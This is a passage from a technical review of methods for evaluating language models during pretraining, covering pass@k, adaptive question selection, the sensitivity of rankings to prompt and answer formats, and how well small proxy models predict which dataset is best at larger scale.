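| One checkpoint, one attempt | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Five merged checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Pass@16 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The paper reports an average of 0.562 for pass@16 on the smallest model, but the four values in that row average 0.71. Monotonicity did not improve on every benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pass@16 alone lowered it on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.66, and the full combination lowered it on MATH from 0.66 to 0.62.

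Extra attempts greatly reduced monotonicity on multiple-choice questions. On CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, it fell from 0.91 with a single answer to 0.30 with pass@4. With four options, four random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, so scores reflect luck more than knowledge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend pass@*k* only for generated answers.

They also tested whether steadier scores lead to better choices. They trained 12 models, each with 243 million active parameters, using different training strategies such as learning-rate schedules, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. When they ranked the base models by single answers, 33 of the 66 pairs (50%) changed order after fine-tuning, so the ranking predicted the final order no better than chance. When they ranked them by pass@16, only 15 pairs (22.7%) changed order, and the rate fell steadily as *k* increased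 from 1 to 16. Two unrelated rankings of 12 models would have 15 or fewer reversals less than 1% of the time. The result is good, but it comes from one small set of very small models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower measurement noise, but this explanation is less convincing than the result. With 16 attempts and *k* = 16, a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so the score doesn't average over attempts. For a problem with *p* = 5%, pass@16 is 56% and its standard deviation is 50 percentage points, compared with 22 for a single attempt and 5 for the average of 16 attempts. Pass@16 is less noisy than a single attempt only when *p* is above about 12%, where most problems are almost always solved within 16 attempts.

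Averaging the 16 attempts, the natural way to reduce noise, gave steadier scores than single answers on three of the four benchmarks, but pass@16 was steadier than the average on all four. A likelier explanation than noise reduction is that pass@16 measures whether the model can solve a problem at all, and this ability may improve more visibly early in training.

That is also the main objection to pass@*k*. If model A always solves the same 60% of problems and never the rest, while model B has a 20% chance on every problem, A leads by 60% to 20% on one attempt, but B leads by 97% to 60% on pass@16. A is better for a user who wants one correct answer. B may be the better starting point for reinforcement learning, which needs occasional successes to reward. Wang and colleagues call pass@*k* a "less stringent success criterion" and value it for showing latent potential. A developer should therefore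 use it to choose base models for further training, not to predict how reliable those models will be without that training.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

Sixteen attempts per problem take about 16 times as much computing power as one. Fluid Benchmarking instead uses fewer questions, chosen to suit the checkpoint. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) borrowed the method from computerised school tests, where a correct answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer leads to an easier one.

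It relies on an item-response model, which has the same form as the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, but applies to single questions:

probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j))).

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is the question's discrimination, which corresponds to the slope in that equation. The team estimated a_j and b_j for six benchmarks from the published results of 102 other models.

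Writing P for the probability above, the information a question provides about a model's ability is

I = a_j² P(1 − P).

A question provides the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. With a discrimination of 1, a question exactly at the model's level provides 0.25 units of information, and one 3 units above that level provides 0.05. Doubling the discrimination of the first question raises its information to 1. The procedure selects the most informative question, updates the estimate of ability from the answer, and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of questions.

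Hofmann and colleagues tested it on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters. The table shows averages with 100 questions per benchmark. Total variation here is the combined size of the ups and downs divided by the net change over the run, so a score that only rises has a value of about 1. Monotonicity is Spearman's rho.

| Method | Total variation | Monotonicity |
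|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 6.1 | 0.85 |

Most of the reduction in noise came from choosing the questions, not from estimating ability. The method also avoided faulty questions, because these are usually poor at separating strong models from weak ones. Its 100-question MMLU tests contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample.

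These results partly answer an earlier criticism by Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of the "false promise" of item-response theory after testing the 100 HellaSwag questions that *tinyBenchmarks* selects with its help. The deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points on the full benchmark to 2.06 on those 100. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem on their checkpoints, where *tinyBenchmarks* had a total variation of 30.5, worse than random questions. They attribute it to using the same questions for every model, since most of a fixed set may be too hard early in training and too easy later.

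Because each checkpoint answers different questions, comparisons between checkpoints depend entirely on the estimated difficulties. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the method cannot distinguish between them when testing a stronger model, and developers have to refit it as models improve. The method also assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. If a change in the data makes a model worse at geometry and better at algebra, its estimated ability in mathematics may stay the same, and the developer would miss both changes.

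## How prompts, answer formats and scoring rules change the ranking

After choosing the tasks and questions, a developer still has to decide how to present each question to the model and how to score the response. These choices can change which of two models ranks higher on a single question, and in one recent experiment they reversed most of the order of six training runs.

### One question, several winners

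*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two answer formats with a school science test question that asks whether Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In cloze form, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The tester adds each option in turn and records the probability the model gives it, so the model never sees the options side by side. In lettered form, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters.

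Suppose two models give these probabilities in cloze form:

| Model | Iron | Magma | Basalt | Quartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Y | 8% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Both models prefer iron, so both are right. But raw probabilities favour short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Many testers therefore divide by length:

score = ln P(answer given the question) / number of characters in the answer.

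For X, iron now scores ln(0.20)/4 = −0.40 and magma scores ln(0.15)/5 = −0.38, so X's answer changes to magma, which is wrong. Y still answers iron, which scores −0.63 against −0.70 for magma.

Accuracy records only whether the right option came first. Answer probability is the probability of the right option itself, and conditional probability is that figure divided by the total for all four options. The same two sets of probabilities then give three different results:

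| Scoring rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no normalisation | Right | Right | Tie |
| Accuracy, normalised by length | Wrong | Right | Y |
| Answer probability | 20% | 8% | X |
| Conditional probability | 53% | 62% | Y |

Answer probability can also be normalised by length. For plain English text, the result equals 2 to the power of minus the bits per byte, so the two measures always rank models in the same order on a single question. The 20% probability that X gives a four-letter word becomes 0.67 after normalisation, which corresponds to 0.58 bits per byte.

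Another correction divides the answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the question. This helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". Gu and colleagues compared four normalisations on 15 base models and chose one for each task. With these choices, scores were within about a point of those from the best option for each model, so using the same sensibly chosen normalisation for every model on a task does limited harm.

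### Why small models fail at letters

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model has to work out the answer and then match it to its letter, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named the second step symbol binding and found that models vary greatly in how well they do it. A small model may work out the right answer and still choose C for almost every question.

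In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) exposed models' preferences for certain answer letters by moving the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama 2 7B rose from 42% to 66%, and from last of 11 models to first, when every right answer was at A, but scored only 23% when every right answer was at D. No real benchmark has such an answer key, but the test shows how much of a weak model's score on multiple-choice questions can come from a preference for one letter.

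Models learn to use the lettered format during training. Gu and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU and found that its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. Later the cloze score levelled off and the lettered score became the better signal. The cloze format understates the ability of strong models. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge in the lettered format and 69.0% in the cloze format. The cloze format also doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above", which makes sense only beside the others.

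The best answer format depends on the task as well as on the model's size. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models without solved examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 64% with letters and 40% in cloze form. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, they averaged 34% with letters and 71% in cloze form. Symbol binding can't fully explain this reversal, because models that manage letters on MMLU can evidently bind symbols. Lee and colleagues suggest that continuing a passage is closer to what pretraining teaches. A developer who uses one format for every task will therefore underrate the models on some of them.

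### Six Norwegian models in reverse order

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a different group from the makers of *Benchmark²*, scored six Norwegian models under two set-ups that a developer could defend. The models differed only in their pretraining data. Both set-ups put five solved examples in the prompt and kept each task's best score over several prompts, but they differed in five other ways:

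| Choice | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Metric | Accuracy | Answer probability |
| Normalisation | None | By characters |
| Common scale for tasks | Chance is 0, perfect is 1 | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
| Average | Over categories of task | Over tasks |

At the end of training, Kendall's tau between the rankings under A and B was −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under A and last under B. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom under A to the top under B. The choice between A and B would therefore have changed which dataset a developer selected.

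This example is probably extreme. Two unrelated rankings of six models would disagree this much about 7% of the time, and set-up B's ranking may be almost unrelated to model quality. Set-up B has models with 2 billion parameters answer with letters, a format that models this small have generally not learned. It also scores the probability of the right letter without comparing it with the probabilities of the other letters. A model that gives every letter 24% would therefore score higher than one that gives every letter 10%, although neither favours the right answer. Part of B's ranking may reflect how likely each model is to produce any letter at all.

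The full study used 26 models with 2 billion parameters, six or seven for each of Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens and tested at 11 checkpoints. The team used 80 tasks and varied eight choices: the five in the table, the number of solved examples, the number of prompts and, for tasks with written answers, whether the model always takes the most likely next token or samples at random. For classification tasks alone, this gave 1,488 combinations of set-up and language-specific option. To check whether the results held for larger models, the team repeated the analysis on checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

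They judged each set-up by monotonicity, separation from chance and ranking consistency. To isolate the effect of one choice, they compared set-ups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better, averaged over the three criteria.

| Option | Comparisons won, 2-billion models | Comparisons won, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
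| Cloze form | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered form | 20% | 38% |
| A single prompt | 37% | 35% |

Accuracy becomes more useful once the model ranks the right answer first, or close to first, on more of the questions. On monotonicity, accuracy's share of comparisons rose from 9% to 53%, while answer probability's fell from 92% to 44%. Most of the lettered form's gain was in ranking consistency, where it rose from 33% to 71%.

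Five solved examples worked better than none, and several prompts worked better than one, at both model sizes. The five examples won 70% of comparisons for the small models, and every method of selecting a set-up chose them in all four languages at both sizes. With several prompts, the study found no clear winner between averaging their scores and keeping the highest. Keeping the highest gives better separation from chance, but Qian and colleagues point out that this is partly automatic. After only 2 billion tokens, when the models had learned very little, the highest accuracy was already 3 points above the average over prompts. The average is safer for monitoring, since it also rises a little more steadily.

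Answer probability has a similar advantage on one of the criteria. The team set its chance level at zero, and any model gives the right answer some probability, so even a useless model counts as better than chance. This does not explain the whole result, because answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on each of the other two criteria. But a smooth, steady signal scores well on all three criteria, and a model that is only learning the style of the answers can produce one, as with bits per byte. Qian and colleagues could test conditional probability, which takes the wrong answers into account, only in Norwegian. There it fell between the other two metrics.

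Whole set-ups carried over to the larger models much less well than the two stable choices did. The correlation (rho) between set-ups' overall scores on small and larger models was 0.66 in Finnish, 0.41 in Spanish, 0.32 in French and 0.30 in Norwegian. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the list, and the best set-ups ranked fairly similarly at both sizes. Choosing one of the top set-ups from small models is therefore safer than a developer would expect from a rho of 0.30.

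The evidence on scale is thin, as the team acknowledges. Three models form only three pairs, so each tau used to calculate their ranking consistency can take only four values without ties. Besides size, the larger models differ from the small ones in data, languages and length of training. The comparison of answer formats covers only Finnish and Norwegian. For the larger models in Norwegian, the best format was a hybrid that lists the options without letters and scores the full text of each.

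### Finished models

The ranking of finished models also depends on how the test is set up. When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options on three MMLU subjects, 12 of the 55 pairs among 11 models changed order, giving a tau of 0.56 with the original ranking. (The paper defines its coefficient as (tau + 1)/2, but the coefficients it reports match the published accuracies only if they are tau itself.) On the full benchmark, replacing the option letters with unusual symbols or switching to cloze scoring moved some models by several places, up to eight. Small changes of wording, such as dropping the subject's name or writing "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:", had little effect, with tau staying above 0.9.

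Instructions for open tasks can matter more. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 open models on paraphrased instructions, with a smaller check on four OpenAI models. On ten simple language tasks, Kendall's W for the model rankings across paraphrases was between 0.27 and 0.54. With so many paraphrases, W almost equals the average rho between two of them, so agreement was typically weak. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a given letter raised one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 46 points on average and lowered another's by 28.

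On 15 of 25 tasks, the team also found a pair of paraphrases whose model rankings had a negative tau. Most of these tasks had nearly 200 paraphrases or more, which makes many thousands of pairs, and the team tested each paraphrase on only 100 examples. The worst of so many pairs will look bad even if typical agreement is good. The team recommends matching the score to its use. A company that will build one prompt into a product should compare each model's score on its best prompt, and a developer of a general model should compare average scores over prompts.

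The rankings of newer models also depend on the set-up. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the same 3,679 questions under 26 set-ups. Tau with the reference ranking averaged 0.42, which means that changing the set-up reversed the order of 29% of model pairs on average. Gemma 4 31B's score ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first at least once, but two of them won only one set-up each, by one and three questions. The other two split the remaining 24. Labelling the options with digits instead of letters changed the winner from Gemma 4 31B to Qwen3 14B.

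Some of this probably reflects how the models' answers were read rather than whether the models could find the right ones. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the scoring program could not parse, and the cloze set-ups test tuned models in a form that suits few of them. He also infers that the benchmark does not determine the order of neighbouring models, because they tie on the questions both answer stably, but only 2% to 9% of the questions were stable for a given pair, too few to separate close models. Stronger evidence for his inference is that the winner changed between letters and digits, with Gemma typically leading by 182 questions when it won and Qwen by 99.

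Typing errors and stray characters have smaller effects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made such changes without altering the meaning of the questions. A single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases, but this figure counts even one swap between neighbours, so the rank correlations are more informative. Without solved examples, they ranged from 0.63 for added quotation marks or line breaks to 0.91 for the mildest changes. Solved examples raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.96. Larger models also lost accuracy, about 9 points for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the worst word-level case.

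Rewording the prompt changes a ranking more when models have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, rewording typically moved a model's overall score by 14% of the distance between the best and worst of 15 models. Strong models still ranked above weak ones, but models in the middle, where scores were close, moved by up to seven places. The scores of successive checkpoints and rival runs are usually at least as close together as those of the middle models.

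### Whether the model or the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They gave models 12 prompt templates and scored the answers either by the probabilities of the options or, for generated answers, with a language model judge. On ARC Challenge, the average rho between the rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with option probabilities and 0.92 with the judge. On MATH, where a program that recognises equivalent formulas scored the answers instead of a judge, it was 0.96.

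The result is a good reason to improve scoring, but not to dismiss prompt sensitivity. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, using the judge raised rho for the same four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. The comparison also changes both how answers are obtained and how they are scored, since one method uses probabilities and the other has a judge score the answer the model writes.

The wording of a judge's prompt can also change the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranked four models under five versions of the judge's instructions. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, tau averaged 0.18, so about 41% of pairs of models changed order. Developers who use a judge should therefore keep its prompt fixed as strictly as the prompt for the models.

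The answer format can change whether a modification seems to help. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared small models before and after compression to 4-bit numbers. On a test of telling true answers from invented ones, compression raised one model's score by 9.8 points in cloze form but lowered it by 13.6 points with letter answers. Both changes were statistically significant. Across models and tests, the two formats' estimates of the effect of compression had a correlation of 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.77. A developer choosing between two versions of a model this small is making the same kind of comparison and therefore needs more than one answer format.

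### One standard or a changing set-up

The strongest reason for a fixed standard is that published scores are otherwise hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues found Llama 3 8B listed at 78.6% in one source and 60.2% in another on ARC Challenge, both described as 25-shot. The scores differed because the first source used letters and the second used the cloze form. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by 11 points in the first source but was level with it in the second. A standard also stops developers from trying several set-ups and publishing only the one that gives their model the best score.

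*OLMES* is an attempt at such a standard for ten multiple-choice tasks. It fixes the wording, the five solved examples and the normalisation for each task, but not the answer format. The tester runs both the cloze form and the letter form and keeps the higher score, so a small model can be judged on the first and a large one on the second. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its OLMo 2 models, follows this rule.

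For finished base models the rule is a sensible compromise, but it puts a break in a training curve. Suppose that one run produces these scores:

| Checkpoint | Cloze | Lettered | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | 38 | 26 | 38 |
| 3 | 39 | 34 | 39 |
| 4 | 40 | 48 | 48 |

The last column jumps by 9 points at the end, although the cloze score shows no sudden gain in knowledge and the lettered score had been climbing since the second checkpoint. The rule can also misrank runs. A second run that scores 42 in cloze form but has not yet learned to answer with letters would rank below the first, 42 to 48, despite being ahead in the only form both can handle.

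The institute announced a later version of its OLMo 7B as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. Under *OLMES* the improvement was 14 points, with the old model scoring 40.5 in cloze form and the new one 54.4 with answer letters. The smaller figure is fairer to the old model, but it still compares scores from two different formats. The gap within either format would be easier to interpret.

Keeping one format throughout avoids the break, but part of the curve is then uninformative, at the start for the lettered format and towards the end for the cloze format. The results from Qian and colleagues support changing at least the metric and the format as the model grows, while keeping the solved examples and multiple prompts throughout.

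The two positions conflict less in monitoring than on a public leaderboard, because the developer has the old checkpoints and can retest them and redraw the whole curve when the set-up changes. Qian and colleagues used about 7,000 GPU hours to test 69 checkpoints of the larger models, or roughly 100 hours per checkpoint. That total covered every set-up in the study, so retesting under a single new set-up should take far fewer. The developer can then keep both curves and rank rival runs only within the same format.

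Developers should set a rule beforehand for when to switch from cloze to letter answers, for example once every competing run is clearly above chance with letters. Otherwise they could time the switch to favour a preferred run. If the two formats still rank the runs differently, the train-before-test results give some reason to trust the cloze form early on. A model can learn an answer format from a modest amount of practice, so a lead based on format alone may not last.

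## Predicting the ranking of large models from small ones

A developer with several candidate datasets can rarely afford to train a full-size model on each. The usual practice is to train a small model on every dataset, rank the small models, and give the large run to the winning dataset. Small models used in this way are proxy models. They save a lot, because training compute is roughly

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

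and developers usually increase both together. A model with 150 million parameters and 15 billion tokens takes about 2% of the compute of one with 1.2 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Comparing 25 datasets at the smaller size therefore takes about half the compute of a single larger run.

The method assumes that the order of the datasets does not change with scale.

### Curves that cross

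A hypothetical graph shows model size along the bottom, in tenfold steps, and score up the side. The curve for dataset A starts high and climbs gently, while the curve for dataset B starts lower but climbs more steeply and crosses above A's.

| Parameters | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 40 | 36 |
| 100 million | 46 | 44 |
| 1 billion | 52 | 52 |
| 10 billion | 58 | 60 |

Someone who relies on the ranking at 100 million parameters will pick A, which is the wrong choice for a model with 10 billion. More careful testing at 100 million would not help, because A really is better at that size. B overtakes A if its gain from the extra size exceeds A's gain by more than A's lead. Here B gains 16 points and A gains 12, a difference of 4 points, and A's lead was only 2.

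*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports cases where the ranking of two training setups reversed as model size increased. Wang and Kanamori varied how many times a model trained on the same 100 million tokens of specialised text, adding general web text so that the specialised text always made up 80% of the total. On a collection of mathematical text, 16 repetitions gave a better model than 8 at 50 million parameters but a worse one at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 repetitions gave the better model in all twelve paired comparisons. The average margin was about 0.5 nats (loss measured with natural logarithms), so the better model typically gave the correct token about 1.7 times as much probability. More repetitions mean longer training, which helps, but repetition also does harm, and in their results the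 harm grew faster with model size than the benefit.

They address this by keeping a shortlist. For two other collections, one medical and one legal, they used models with 35 to 80 million parameters to pick three of seven repetition counts before training anything larger. Both shortlists contained the best of the seven at 200 million and at 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count at 80 million parameters would have raised the loss at 520 million by 0.85 nats on the medical text and 2.49 on the legal text.

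A small run can miss the effect of repeating data, because it needs fewer tokens and may use each text only once. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI corrects for this by shrinking each data source in proportion to the length of the small run, so that the small run repeats the source about as often as the final run will.

The best mixture of training sources can change with model size too. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with a higher share of knowledge text and lower shares of mathematics and code.

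### DataDecide

Crossings are clearly possible, but a developer also needs to know how common they are. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained the models needed to measure this, which Heineman and colleagues also used in their work on signal and noise. The team used 25 datasets from well-known sources such as Dolma, C4, FineWeb and DCLM, in versions that differed in filtering, mixing and deduplication. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They planned to train each model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the second and third runs early for every size below 1 billion parameters.

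The target was the ranking of the datasets at 1 billion parameters, based on the average of three complete runs. The evaluation used ten multiple-choice tasks, scored by accuracy in cloze form.

Results from models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets correctly, a tau of 0.6. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the share of pairs ordered correctly by roughly the same amount. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted the order about as well as a finished run of a smaller model that had used the same compute.

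Even a perfect method would probably not reach 100%, because the target ranking is uncertain. On most tasks, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets. The difference between the scores of two such datasets, each averaged over three runs, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Some of the 20% of wrong decisions must therefore be between datasets that score almost the same, where the wrong choice lowers the score only slightly.

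Tasks differed greatly in how well small models predicted the ranking of large ones. ARC Easy gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, and MMLU was also predictable early. HellaSwag needed much more compute, and SocialIQA was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter target models themselves predicted the ranking better than chance. Differences in the tasks' signal-to-noise ratios explain much of this variation.

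Ranking the small models by the probability of the correct answer, instead of by accuracy, raised decision accuracy above 80% on five benchmarks, with 0.01% of the large models' compute. These included the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, on which small models' accuracy had been useless for predicting the ranking. The team still ranked the large models by accuracy, unlike Heineman and colleagues in their bits-per-byte comparison. On two mathematics tests, changing only the small models' metric did not help, and decision accuracy passed 80% only when the team also scored the large models by probability.

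Summing the probabilities of all the answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as using the correct answer alone. At this scale, the useful signal may mostly be a model's familiarity with the kind of text in a task. Closer to the target size, accuracy and other metrics that account for wrong answers usually became better predictors.

### When a scaling law should win

A ranking at one size ignores how fast each curve is rising. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to scale. To use one for choosing data, a developer trains several sizes on each dataset, fits a curve to the results, and compares the curves at the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tested a common two-step version. The first step predicts the loss L on a task from compute C, and the second converts that loss into accuracy:

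L = A / C^α + E,

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

The other letters are constants that the developer estimates from the small models. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute.

In principle, a scaling law should win when curves cross between the proxy and the target, because a single size cannot reveal the crossing. The drawback is that extrapolation multiplies noise. Suppose every score in the earlier table has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer draws a straight line through the scores at 10 and 100 million parameters and extends it to 10 billion:

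predicted lead = 3 × lead at 100 million − 2 × lead at 10 million.

The standard deviation of the lead at one size is 1.4 points, but that of the predicted lead is 5.1.

| Pair of datasets | Ranking at 100 million is right | Extrapolation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Curves cross, as in the table | 8% | 65% |
| Curves stay 2 points apart | 92% | 65% |

In this example, extrapolation leads to better decisions overall only if about a third of all pairs cross. Training models at more sizes would reduce the noise but take more compute.

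The DataDecide results are consistent with this. None of the eight scaling-law methods led to better decisions than single-size rankings that used the same compute. The 150-million-parameter ranking was wrong on only about a fifth of pairs, and noise caused some of those errors, so curves must have crossed fairly rarely above that size. Magnusson and colleagues also report that the curves they observed crossed often, but they could not easily tell true crossings from noise.

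The best of the eight methods predicted scores with an average error of 2.6 points, and the worst with an error of 65. Even the smaller error could reverse the ranking of two datasets whose scores are a point apart, unless the error was the same for both.

### The dispute over predictable scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, doubt that task scores follow simple laws. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, showed no trend or got worse.

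They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which dataset looks better. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, models trained on RedPajama did better at a given loss than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on web text. The order reversed when loss was measured on program code. This is a serious problem for developers who compare datasets by loss, but it doesn't affect comparisons of scores at equal compute, because changing the text used to measure loss doesn't change the models' CoQA scores.

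A reply came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method adds the errors of both steps, and they predict accuracy directly from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, Q rises from 25% to 50%, then to 71% and 84%. The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for fitting. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K.

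The reply shows that many popular benchmarks are predictable when one developer trains all the models in a consistent way. It tested only whether the formula could forecast scores for a given training recipe, so it does not show that the formula can choose between datasets. An average error of 2 points is small for planning a run but may be larger than the gap between two good datasets. The fits also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, as small models often do.

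Lourie's later work is more optimistic about small models, though not for choosing data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that loss follows a scaling law even in models with 4 to 34 million parameters, if the developer tunes the training settings thoroughly enough. The law was barely visible with 16 combinations of settings per model size, and an accurate fit took 256. The team limits its method to comparing model designs on the same data, because models with equal loss tend to have equal ability there but may not if their training data differ.

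### Settings that suit one dataset

Tuning also matters when the datasets differ. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of training every proxy with identical settings. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original dataset did better at one common learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate. Developers normally tune the large run to its dataset, so they need to know which dataset is best when each is used with its own best settings.

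A single training step shows how the order can flip. To a good approximation, a step with learning rate η changes the test loss by

−η*g* + η²*h*/2.

Here *g* measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and *h* measures how sharply the loss curves along that direction. Suppose dataset A has *g* = 1 and *h* = 10, and dataset B has *g* = 0.8 and *h* = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss slightly more than B does (0.0095 against 0.0079). At 0.1, B lowers it more (0.07 against 0.05). With a very small learning rate, the second term almost disappears.

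The team therefore recommends training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets with larger models of up to 1 billion parameters, tuning each one to its own dataset. Rho between the small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 with much lower ones.

According to the team's analysis, training with a tiny learning rate mostly measures how closely the training text resembles the test text. Ten of the 23 datasets were variants of the Pile, and the main test was loss on held-out text from the Pile, so the test may favour the method. Agreement on ordinary benchmarks also improved, which suggests that resemblance is not the whole explanation. The experiments used each text only once, so they do not cover the repetition that caused the crossings Wang and Kanamori found.

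The criticism applies to DataDecide, which chose its learning rates by model size and used the same ones for every dataset. Its 80% figure measures how well small models predict large ones when neither has a learning rate tuned to its dataset. Agreement with tuned large models could be lower.

### Ranking datasets by how well models follow a solution

A very small model that cannot solve most test problems can still predict each next token of a correct solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses these predictions to rank datasets without having the models answer the tasks. The method still needs the tasks' questions and a worked solution to each from a person or a stronger model.

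At every token *t* of the solution, the team calculates a measure *m*_t of how well the small model's prediction matches, and a weight *w*_t for that token's importance. The score is the weighted average:

score = Σ *w*_t *m*_t / Σ *w*_t.

Combining ten measures with eight kinds of weight gives 80 proxy metrics. The best one for choosing data was frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy. This is the share of the solution's tokens that are among the model's five most likely next tokens, with common tokens given more weight. If four tokens have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the model misses only the rarest, its score is 9/10, compared with 3/4 without weighting.

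The team tested the metrics on the 25 DataDecide datasets, using models with 4 to 90 million parameters and solutions written by Llama 3.3 70B. The target was again the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on the ten tasks. The best metric reached a decision accuracy above 85% using, for each dataset, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train one target model. Testing all 25 datasets this way would take about 0.03% of that compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' task scores took about 10,000 times more compute than the best metric to reach the same decision accuracy.

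The previous best method on these datasets was rBridge, introduced in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025). It also has small models read solutions by a stronger model, but gives more weight to the tokens that the stronger model was confident about. rBridge therefore requires the stronger model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide, while the new metrics require only the text of the solutions.

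The 85% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 metrics using the same datasets on which they report the result. In a separate experiment on ranking finished models, the best single metric had an average rho of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it on some tasks and tested it on others. The method saves so much compute that it would still be useful after a similar drop, but a developer should choose the metric before comparing new datasets.

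### How small a proxy can be

Studies disagree about the smallest useful proxy. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) compared mixtures of web topics for the Olmo 3 models. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters ranked the mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a correlation (rho) of about 0.89. The correlation was only 0.73 for proxies with 1 million parameters.

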